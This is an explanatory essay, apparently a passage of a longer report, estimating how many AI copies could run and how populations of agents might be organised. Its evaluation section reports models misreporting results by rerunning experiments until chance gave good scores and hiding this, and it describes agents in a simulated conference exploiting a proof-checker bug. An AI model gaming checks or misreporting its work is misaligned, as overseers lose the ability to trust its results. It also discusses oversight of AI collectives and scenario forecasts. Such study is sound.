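Amodei wrote that the computers that trained a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, but he did not show the arithmetic. A reader can make a rough estimate knowing only how much text the developer used in the training run and how long the run took.

### From a training run to a number of copies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let N be the number of weights the model uses for each token (its active parameters) and D the number of tokens it trains on. To produce one token, a computer multiplies each of those weights by a number and adds up the results, which takes about 2N arithmetic operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer runs the model forwards and then works backwards to find how each weight should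 change. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations.

If a cluster of chips finishes the run in T seconds, it performs 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing by the 2N operations for each new token gives the rate at which the same cluster could write:

tokens per second ≈ (6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

Model size, N, cancels out, so the answer is the same for a small model and a large one if both were trained on the same amount of text in the same time.

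Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The formula gives about 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each, or 50,000 copies writing ten times faster. Ten tokens a second is roughly human speed, if we generously assume that people think several times faster than they talk.

Amodei's definition requires millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million would need to produce 100 million tokens a second at the lower speed and a billion at the higher one, so the example falls short by a factor of about 20 to 200. Amodei had in mind the larger clusters projected for about 2027, but the number of copies grows more slowly than computing power because developers tend to increase a model's size and its training text together. With ten times the computing power and the same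 100 days, a developer might use about three times as many weights and three times as much text. The number of copies would only triple, because the rest of the extra power would go into running larger and, the developer hopes, more capable copies.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that chips are as productive when a model writes as when it trains, but during writing they spend much of their time waiting for memory. In training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step. One fetch can serve many copies, but the chip also has to fetch each copy's context separately. For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares chips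 by their memory and the links between chips as well as by operations per second.

Copies run faster when fewer of them share a chip, but each fetch then serves fewer copies. Making the copies ten times faster therefore reduces their number by more than nine-tenths, so 50,000 is an optimistic figure for the fast version of the example.

Agents also have to read their instructions, documents and tool output. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, although a computer can read many at once and save the results for later. Models now often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 10 tokens a second, a copy that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning takes five minutes to begin its reply.

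Other omitted factors would raise the estimate. A company can run a model with less precise numbers than it used in training, which saves memory, and it usually owns more chips than the ones in its training cluster. The estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

### How fast the number could grow

The gap between the example and Amodei's definition might close quickly. Genewein and colleagues identify three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with about a third as much computing each year. Multiplied together, these trends increase "effective compute" 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. In this measure, an algorithm that halves the computing needed for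 a task is equivalent to doubling the hardware.

At that rate, a shortfall of 20 times would take about 16 months to close, and a shortfall of 200 times about two years and four months. After ten years, there could be 10 billion AI instances for each one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. These figures assume that the copies' level of ability stays fixed. A developer that uses the growth to run larger models gets fewer copies, and Genewein and colleagues warn that much useful work may require the larger models. In cyber-defence, cheap AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it. Companies may also use the new capacity for research and simulations.

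The cost of running AI can fall even if investment stops growing. Better hardware and more efficient algorithms would together cut the cost of a fixed workload by at least a factor of four every year. At a fourfold annual reduction, an AI job that uses $1 billion of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Prices have so far fallen faster than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question when scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest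 just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which don't let anyone run more copies on the same chips.

Other ways of measuring give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly price falls of between tenfold and a thousandfold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that, after adjusting for model quality, prices only about halved each year. One likely reason this is so far below 13-fold is that Roodman and Bye followed the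 cheapest option at each moment, whereas Zhu followed prices across the market, where many customers pay for models that are no longer the best value.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Tokens became cheaper, but reasoning models used so many more of them that buyers saved nothing. For a population of agents, the price per task is more relevant than the price per token, because a company whose chips produce ten times as many tokens has ten times the workforce only if a job takes the same number of tokens as before. Customers may be getting better work for their money, but that would be a gain in quality rather than in the number of agents.

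### How many agents the world's chips could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its estimate on the supply of AI chips rather than on one training run. The supply of fast memory limits how many chips manufacturers can build, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants.

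They estimated that tens to hundreds of millions of agents could run using the most capable models of late 2026. Agents do not sleep or take weekends, so these could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Delays in building data centres could postpone all of this.

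The total covers every company's chips and every use of them. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies was for a single developer, so the world's hardware would have to grow further before one company could run that many copies of a top model. An hour of an agent's time also doesn't equal a fixed amount of human labour, because agents can type much faster than people but some of what they produce is useless.

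Li and Bye also ask who would pay for so much work. If companies used only a fifth of the computing to serve paying customers at current prices, they would earn between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold each year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand will have to grow faster than it ever has, prices will fall, or many of the possible agents will never run.

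AI developers' own demand for agents could keep growing. If agents can do AI research, they can make the next model more capable or cheaper to run, which gives the developer better researchers or more of them. Genewein and colleagues point out that this feedback loop could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the total rises. In practice some shortage would slow the loop, but nobody yet knows at what point. The main forecasts about populations of copies concern this loop.

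### A research company made of copies

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of these forecasts, is a story that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues made the story concrete so that readers could later judge who had been right. The story up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends. They regarded the rest as much less certain, and thought it plausible that the advances they placed in 2027 would happen up to five times faster or slower.

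They measured the effect of AI labour with a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research using AI improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments, but not the growth of computing power. That growth accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. A high multiplier also uses up the available discoveries sooner. If human researchers would reach the limits of an approach in five to ten years, AIs working 100 times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

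The story gives these figures for the workforce:

| Date in the story | Model | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | – | – | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | thousands | – | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | – | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50 times | about 50 |

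In March, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million at normal speed. But algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra programming labour brings diminishing returns and the experiments still need chips.

Between the March and September rows, the number of copies grows by half and each copy runs about two-thirds faster, so the population can do about 2.5 times as much thinking. The multiplier rises more than twelvefold, so most of the increase has to come from what each copy can do. Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer that lacks "research taste", the judgement to choose promising questions and experiments, whereas a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The forecast therefore describes what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence at least as much as collective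 superintelligence.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario Dean co-wrote, gives the hardware assumptions. It projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, and the leading company's 3.4-fold because its share will also grow. By then, the company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed on only 6% of its computing power, mostly with chips specialised for running models. Dean assumed that humans think at 10 words a second, so each copy would produce 500 words a second and all the copies together 500 million, about 100 times the output of the cluster in the worked example. Dean based these calculations on memory speed rather than arithmetic speed, which avoids the main weakness of the simple formula. But the result also depends on the AIs having found large efficiency gains by then.

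Li and Bye's estimate, which allows a rough check on Dean's number of copies, comes to about 33 to 167 million top-tier agents worldwide. A company that had a fifth of the world's chips and used 6% of them for AI researchers could run between 400,000 and 2 million agents, a range that includes Dean's figure. However, those agents would run at the speed of ordinary services in 2026. Running them at Dean's speed would sharply reduce their number unless the models became more efficient.

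### How the copies work together

In *AI 2027*, AI agents gradually go from being separate assistants to forming an organisation. With Agent-2, every human researcher manages a team of AIs. By June 2027, the copies form "a giant corporation of AIs" inside OpenBrain, the human company, with its own subdivisions and managers. Running the agents takes 6% of OpenBrain's computing power, and their experiments take 25%. The agents run huge numbers of small experiments every day and report the results to their managers. Human researchers give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to keep up with the agents' findings. When a researcher suggests an idea, the agents often reply that they tested it thoroughly three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Even so, research would slow by half without the humans.

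In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to train copies to cooperate, whereas Amodei's definition assumes that they can collaborate as people do. The scenario describes large organisations of Agent-2 copies as not very effective, even though the members have the same weights. After Agent-3 has automated programming, OpenBrain uses it to build training exercises in which a copy has to make progress on a research problem with a thousand others, sharing a few hundred chips. The score rises with how impressive their joint result is.

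Shared memory also holds the organisation together. Agents in 2025 kept notes in text, but Agent-3 stores memories as lists of numbers, which hold more information than words. Every agent in a company or a type of job shares some of these memory banks, so a copy can use what another has learned without waiting for the next round of training. AI 2027 says that no leading company was known to have built this into its best models at the time of writing. It also says that the AIs that first automate AI research might still reason in ordinary English, which would make their work much easier for people to follow.

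By September, people at OpenBrain have begun to say that "Agent-4 thinks" something, meaning all the copies together. AI 2027 links this change in language to a change in the staff's relationship with the copies. The staff can barely follow the research, and their role is roughly that of a board of directors, which usually wants to know what the company has decided and seldom which employee first proposed it.

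The story goes further and calls the copies a "superorganism", as Shulman had done, with wants such as continuing AI research and gaining knowledge and influence. The reasoning is that all the copies went through the same training and so have the same drives. But copies with the same drives can still disagree about a plan, because each has seen different evidence. Earlier in the story, OpenBrain's safety team relies on this difference in what copies have seen when it erases a copy's memory, asks it the same question in a different framing, and treats any change in the answer as suspicious. The case for calling the copies one collective in September therefore depends on their shared memory and chain of command as well as their identical weights.

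### Two other forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar prediction in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He argued that hundreds of millions of such AIs could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. That would be at least a tenfold speed-up, the level OpenBrain reaches in June 2027. Aschenbrenner's population is much larger because it would use the whole stock of chips for running models, while OpenBrain uses a small share of its chips to run fewer, very fast copies.

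In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered research in general, not just AI research. They combined growth in the hardware for running models, about 2.5-fold a year, with efficiency gains of about tenfold a year. If those trends continued once AIs could do the work of human researchers, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, compared with only a few per cent for human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse concluded that the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade or less, and that growth slower than this would still be far outside historical experience.

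Aschenbrenner's forecast requires AI to succeed in one field, where experiments run on the same kind of hardware as the automated researchers. The broader forecast also depends on laboratories, factories and clinical trials, which Amodei lists as obstacles. The enormous growth rates in both forecasts apply to the supply of research labour, and a separate argument is needed for how much more knowledge that labour would produce.

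### How the forecasts have fared

Computing capacity has grown about as fast as forecasters expected. Dean forecast 2.25-fold annual growth, and Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity, measured in operations per second, had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips have improved more at running agents than in arithmetic speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that the new capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

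The growth in capacity to run agents is still well below the 25-fold that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast, but Li counted only improvements in chips, while their forecast also included improvements in models. Multiplying Li's figure by the threefold efficiency gain that Genewein and colleagues assume gives about 14-fold a year.

*AI 2027* now qualifies its dates. Notes added in 2025 explain that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates with even odds of coming earlier or later, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, and a revised forecast in July 2025 made the median a year and a half later. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures, keeps 2027 as one of the leading possibilities and argues that many of the same events could follow if superhuman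 AI arrived in 2030 or 2035. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to test the boldest claims, because OpenBrain does not have its 200,000 superhuman programmers until March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario.

In the story, AI learns to program first and develops research judgement later, and this order can be tested. Programming has come first. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that most people he met at leading AI companies now programmed entirely through AI systems. He regarded this as automating a major component of AI research. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for the smaller Luna model by itself, from fairly loose instructions. Anthropic estimated in mid-2026 that people made less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its work, but added that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

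Agents' research judgement has lagged behind their engineering. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to work on them. The researchers who had written the papers then marked the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They misjudged what would be worth publishing, were slow to abandon failing approaches, and responded unimaginatively when a research design turned out to be flawed.

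Epoch AI gave models a more sharply defined problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Each model had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. This gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

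Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This would do more damage in a large population. If 200,000 copies each submitted their luckiest run, the highest scores would mostly reflect luck, and somebody would have to repeat the experiments to find the real improvements, using computing power that is already scarce in *AI 2027*.

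Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper during training, did better but did not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique. Fable 5.1 tried the same thing but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Models that probably already knew the technique still struggled to make it work, so having ideas is not the only difficulty. This counts slightly against *AI 2027*, in which Agent-2 is almost as good as the best humans at carrying out experiments by January 2027. But Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have, and they tested individual agents rather than an organisation that could divide up the work.

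*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the testing organisation METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In the same month, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

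Forecasters who know these results still disagree by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development and become better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040. On that timetable, if Li and Bye are right about the chips, companies could have hundreds of millions of agents many years before those agents had the abilities the forecasts assume. Until then, people would still have to choose the research questions and check the answers.

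## How could a population of AIs be organised?

In Amodei's definition, the copies work together as humans would, but humans work together in armies, markets and universities, which are good at different things. The choice of organisation would matter most if individual AIs stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues consider what could happen if each AI levelled off at about human ability while computing power kept growing. Developers could then run millions of AIs, and the group might become superintelligent even though no member was. To qualify, the group would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time.

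Genewein and colleagues leave open which problems a group could solve that its members could not solve alone. They argue that collective intelligence in human organisations comes mainly from parallel work, which overcomes the limits on one person's time and attention, and from specialisation, which makes people different enough to achieve things together that identical people could not. Copies of a model can work in parallel immediately, but they all start with the same skills.

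### What copies can do that people cannot

A company can copy an AI together with its memory. If one instance has spent a week reading the company's laboratory records, the company can save it and start a hundred copies that have already done the reading. The company can also pause an instance halfway through a job and resume it months later on a different computer. An AI paused for six months during an animal experiment takes up only storage, whereas a human research team would still have to be paid and might lose some of its members.

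Copies can also pool their experience. The simplest way is to record everything each copy reads and does, so that other copies can search the record or train on it. Genewein and colleagues warn that such records can mislead a learner, because they show what another agent did but not always why. For example, one copy might skip a chemical because it had seen a failed test. Another copy that learned only from the skipping might then avoid similar chemicals for no good reason.

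Copies with identical weights can share what they learn more directly. A thousand copies can each calculate from their own work how training should change each weight, then average the results and all apply that average. Their weights remain identical but now reflect the work of all thousand. Different models cannot do this, because a given weight in one has no counterpart in the other.

Today's models can read several books in seconds, and future copies might share lists of numbers instead of text, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*. But machines that can send everything may never need to work out what is important. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simple models of the world partly because they can communicate so little of what they think.

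### Copies under central direction

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a company made of such copies in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He was only 25% sure that the essay was roughly right. Patel thought people paid too much attention to how clever each AI would be and too little to what AIs could do because they are digital. Companies today struggle to hire and train talented people, but an automated company could spread the cost of training over a million copies, so it could afford to give one outstanding engineer several doctorates' worth of knowledge. It could also copy a whole team known to work well, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects.

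Patel expected management to change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee about 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on filtered reports. In the essay, copies of an AI Pichai replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the software and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" learns from everything the copies see. It also sends out smaller, specialised versions of itself and later reabsorbs what they have learned. Patel thought Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this role, since a single good strategic decision could be worth billions.

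A drug company could work in the same way. Suppose its owners want a drug that slows kidney scarring. They give this goal to a central instance, the director, which picks 50 proteins that might cause the scarring and assigns 200 copies to each. The copies read the literature, design molecules that might block their protein and order tests from an automated laboratory. One copy notices that a common test gives false positives for molecules that glow. It adds a note to the shared record, and within seconds the other 9,999 stop trusting those results. Human scientists at competing companies might each have to discover the problem for themselves.

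The director of this company can create specialists by ordering further training for a copy and then duplicating the result. Patel expected the specialists to differ more in skills and judgement than in factual knowledge, because facts take up so little room in a large model that a plumbing AI might as well know physics.

The same arrangement spreads mistakes. If a famous but flawed paper has ruled out the protein that causes the scarring, 200 copies asked to review the paper may all accept it. Bad habits can also spread between agents as quickly as good advice. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and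 finally staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats or get an experimenter to step in. The researchers who ran the simulation thought such powers could have contained the cheating.

Patel argued that an automated firm avoids the usual conflict between managers and employees because the copies all want the same thing. The conflict is instead between the shareholders and the AI managers, who know everything about the company while the shareholders know almost nothing. He also accepted the writer Gwern Branwen's point that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which in a market economy is profit or loss. Without one, a company can become very efficient at the wrong thing. For the kidney project, the outside measure is whether patients get better, which the copies can learn only from the trials, however much they communicate with each other.

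### A market of specialists

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a population of agents with no single owner. It argues that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In the paper's example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. One agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes programs to analyse them, and an orchestrator, which divides the work and combines the results, writes the summary.

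Part of this argument is now dated, as Drexler's is, because a leading model of late 2026 could produce the whole report by itself. The part about cost is stronger. Using the most capable model to extract figures from a document is expensive, so buyers will look for something cheaper that is good enough. As long as prices differ, buyers will have a use for specialised agents and for routers, which are programs that send each task to a suitable agent.

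*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) explains how such agents might pay one another, using scientific research as an example. Research often needs equipment, simulators or data that belong to someone else, so agents working for different organisations would need a way to compensate each other. In a market version of the kidney project, a patients' charity offers a reward for a compound that passes certain tests. To compete for it, an agent that designs molecules buys tissue data from a hospital's agent and a safety prediction from an agent that only makes such predictions, then bids for time in an automated laboratory.

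The charity sets the goal, and the other participants join in because they are paid. They need to know only what the kidney project offers for laboratory time, not why it matters. If the molecule wins, the designer gets the reward, but part of it has to go back to the hospital, the safety agent and anyone whose data they relied on, since they all contributed. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving credit according to how useful each contribution turned out to be. An agent whose safety predictions often prove right can then charge more for them, which gives it a reason to get better at safety and ignore everything else. Specialisation therefore grows without anyone planning it. Measuring each agent's usefulness is hard, especially when ten contributions were all necessary.

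The price system also gives agents reasons to withhold information. A competitor that discovers the fault in the test for glowing molecules gains by letting the others waste their money. A rare disease may also attract no agents if its patients have little to spend.

Markets that run faster than people can follow are also unstable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in American share prices. In the drug market, a false report of liver damage could make hundreds of agents cancel their orders before anyone checked it. If a drug did harm a volunteer, it would be hard to say who was responsible because so many agents were involved, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. In both papers, Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating agent markets from the human economy, for example by giving agents their own currency. *Distributional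 AGI Safety* adds that people could approve agents' actions before they take effect outside the market.

Unequal wealth is a further difficulty. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. It proposes a remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined auctioning resources among people who all start with the same amount of money. Dworkin considered the result fair if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own. With equal budgets, a small charity's agent could bid against a large company's for laboratory time, though Tomašev and colleagues admit that the company's agent might still bid more skilfully.

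### Would fast communication make hierarchy unnecessary?

Human organisations have layers of managers partly because nobody can listen to thousands of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for deep hierarchies. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) calculate that n members who all communicate directly with each other need n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately, while a central hub needs only n. For 10,000 copies, a hub needs 10,000 links instead of almost 100 million.

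The director at the hub still has to read what the copies send. If each of the 10,000 copies writes 10 tokens a second, together they produce 100,000 tokens a second, which would fill a million-token context window in ten seconds. The director therefore has to work from summaries, and other agents have to decide what to leave out of them, which is much of what middle managers do in human organisations.

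Summaries allow a much flatter organisation. If each summary is 500 tokens, about a page, the director can read 2,000 of them at once. With one layer of managers who can do the same, it could direct 4 million copies. Human managers with ten subordinates each would need seven levels below the chief executive to cover as many people. Patel's 30,000 AI managers fit this human hierarchy, since they occupy the same positions as the people they replace. Unlike those people, they share the director's judgement and have no careers to protect when they pass on bad news.

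In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek raised a deeper objection to central direction. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planner with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no planner could ever have that information, because much of it is what particular people know about their own time and place and often cannot put into words. He concluded that decisions should be left to the person on the spot.

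Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument in two ways. It turns more local knowledge into data that can be sent to the centre, and it lets the centre process far more of that data. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a supermarket chain can now find this in its sales records.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The number λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, so 1 means no improvement. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value alone, for example, central ownership is certain to produce more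 when joint direction makes effort over 60% more valuable. But if the managers have knowledge that nobody else can acquire, the chain does better when they own their cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. AI strengthens the case for central ownership by making this knowledge transferable.

This model only partly fits copies of an AI. A café manager works harder if she owns the café, because she would still have it if negotiations with the chain failed. A copy with no interests of its own doesn't need that incentive, so the case for letting it make local decisions depends only on what it knows.

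The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) recalled Hayek's remark that some knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", and considered the implication that even a very powerful language model could not handle it. The kidney project has knowledge of this kind. A technician may know that one incubator runs slightly warm. A sensor could record the temperature, but only if somebody thought of installing one. Until they face the choice, patients may not know how much nausea they would accept to postpone dialysis by a year.

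Other knowledge would be easy to send, but its owner refuses to share it. A rival company's list of failed molecules might save the project a year, but the rival has no reason to hand it over, and faster communication does not change that. Hayek's argument therefore still mostly applies between companies with different owners, but it applies much less inside a company made of copies, where any copy can read another's records.

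Decentralisation can work better than central planning even when communication is excellent. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a stylised traffic problem in which a planner controlling most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that was both in each participant's interest and able to survive competition. Only decentralised competition gave the best result for everyone.

The economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm holds that companies exist because it is often cheaper to organise work internally than to buy each piece of it on the market. Patel inferred that AI companies will grow much larger, because copies of the same model can communicate with each other more cheaply than anything else can. But *Distributional AGI Safety* describes shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, that make it cheaper for unrelated agents to find and use one another. The costs of organising work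 internally and of buying it on the market are both falling, and the size of companies will depend on which falls further. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger companies and more concentrated industries, and warn that political power may become more concentrated as a result. Acemoglu had a similar concern about the few corporations that lead AI development.

### People and agents in one society

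Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect intelligence to grow "like a city" rather than into one enormous mind (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, *Science*, March 2026). They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not have to understand the economy that the accounts made possible. They think AI continues this history because language models learn from the written record of human social life.

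Evans and colleagues expect people and agents to work in shifting combinations. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single agent with colleagues in the afternoon. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part, and combine the results. Each copy could do the same with its own part. They think disagreement among agents would be useful and that designers should build it in.

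Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study of single models. They found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a conversation between different points of view as they work, with questions and corrections. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but it became more common when training rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers amplified this behaviour, accuracy on hard problems rose.

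Evans and colleagues propose organising a society of AI agents through institutions with defined roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. They argue that the usual way of correcting AI, in which people rate a model's answers, resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot cope with billions of agents. They also want AI systems with different values to check one another. For instance, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination.

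If the kidney project were organised this way, patients and doctors would help set the goal, including which side effects are tolerable. Some agents would design the molecules, and another would look for flaws in each proposal. A safety board of people and agents could stop the work, and a regulator would use its own AI to examine the company's data. Members would share information through arguments and written decisions as well as prices and reports. They would specialise partly because of their roles and partly because of things only some of them have, such as a medical licence or kidney disease.

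*Distributional AGI Safety* also allows for people in the collective, but in a subordinate role. Agents might set the objectives themselves and hire human experts for narrow tasks or physical work. From outside, this group could look almost the same as one in which people decide what the project is for, with the same people and agents exchanging the same messages.

That position would be hard to keep because agents would far outnumber people. Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents, and even one trillion would be 125 per person. Agents also read and write far faster than people do. A safety board that receives 500 detailed reports a day may keep its formal power to stop the project but no longer be able to properly judge when to use it.

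The comparison with a courtroom has a weakness too. Any qualified person can be the judge, but the judge and the two lawyers are different people with different experiences, so they may notice different things. If copies of one model fill all three positions, they may all overlook the same flaw in the evidence. For the same reason, a regulator's AI is a better check on a company's AI if a different developer trained it.

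### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, replied in a March 2026 blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme was not convinced that AI agents will be cleverer together than alone just because people are. People are also stupid together, and he saw examples every day in the public debate about AI. Academic science produces less for the money spent on it as it grows, which suggests that collective intelligence does not simply increase with size. Holme suggested that collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out. If so, humanity has advanced as far as it easily can, and agents that learned from humanity will reach the same limit.

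Holme also distrusted using human society as a guide to AI agents, because commercial pressure may soon make agents quite unlike people. He noted that those who promise a breakthrough often stand to gain from it. Three members of a research team at Google wrote the *Science* essay, and Google DeepMind produced *From AGI to ASI* and both papers on agent markets.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 count against the idea of a wall, although they came mostly from agents working alone. They could still be credited to groups if a single reasoning model already contains a society, but then every success by one agent would be a group success, and it is hard to see what result could count against the theory.

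Diminishing returns are also less of an obstacle for AI than for people. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers could grow 18-fold in about 15 months at no extra cost. These researchers would still have to wait for experiments, however.

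The best reply to Holme is that Evans and colleagues never claimed that size alone makes a crowd of agents intelligent. That is why they want designers to put as much effort into institutions as into the agents. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* similarly argues that groups of people go wrong when members leave the work to others or copy the majority against their better judgement. They do well when something preserves disagreement and uses it, as peer review does in science. At the simulated mathematics conference, cheating spread among the agents by imitation, and those who objected had no institution to turn to.

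Copies also make it possible to study such failures by experiment. A researcher can start a thousand agents from the same saved state under two sets of rules and compare the results, which nobody can do with a country and its laws. This would meet Holme's objection to analogies, because the evidence would come from the agents themselves. It would also let researchers find out which story is true before going further, as he urges.

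### Reinvesting the gains from specialisation

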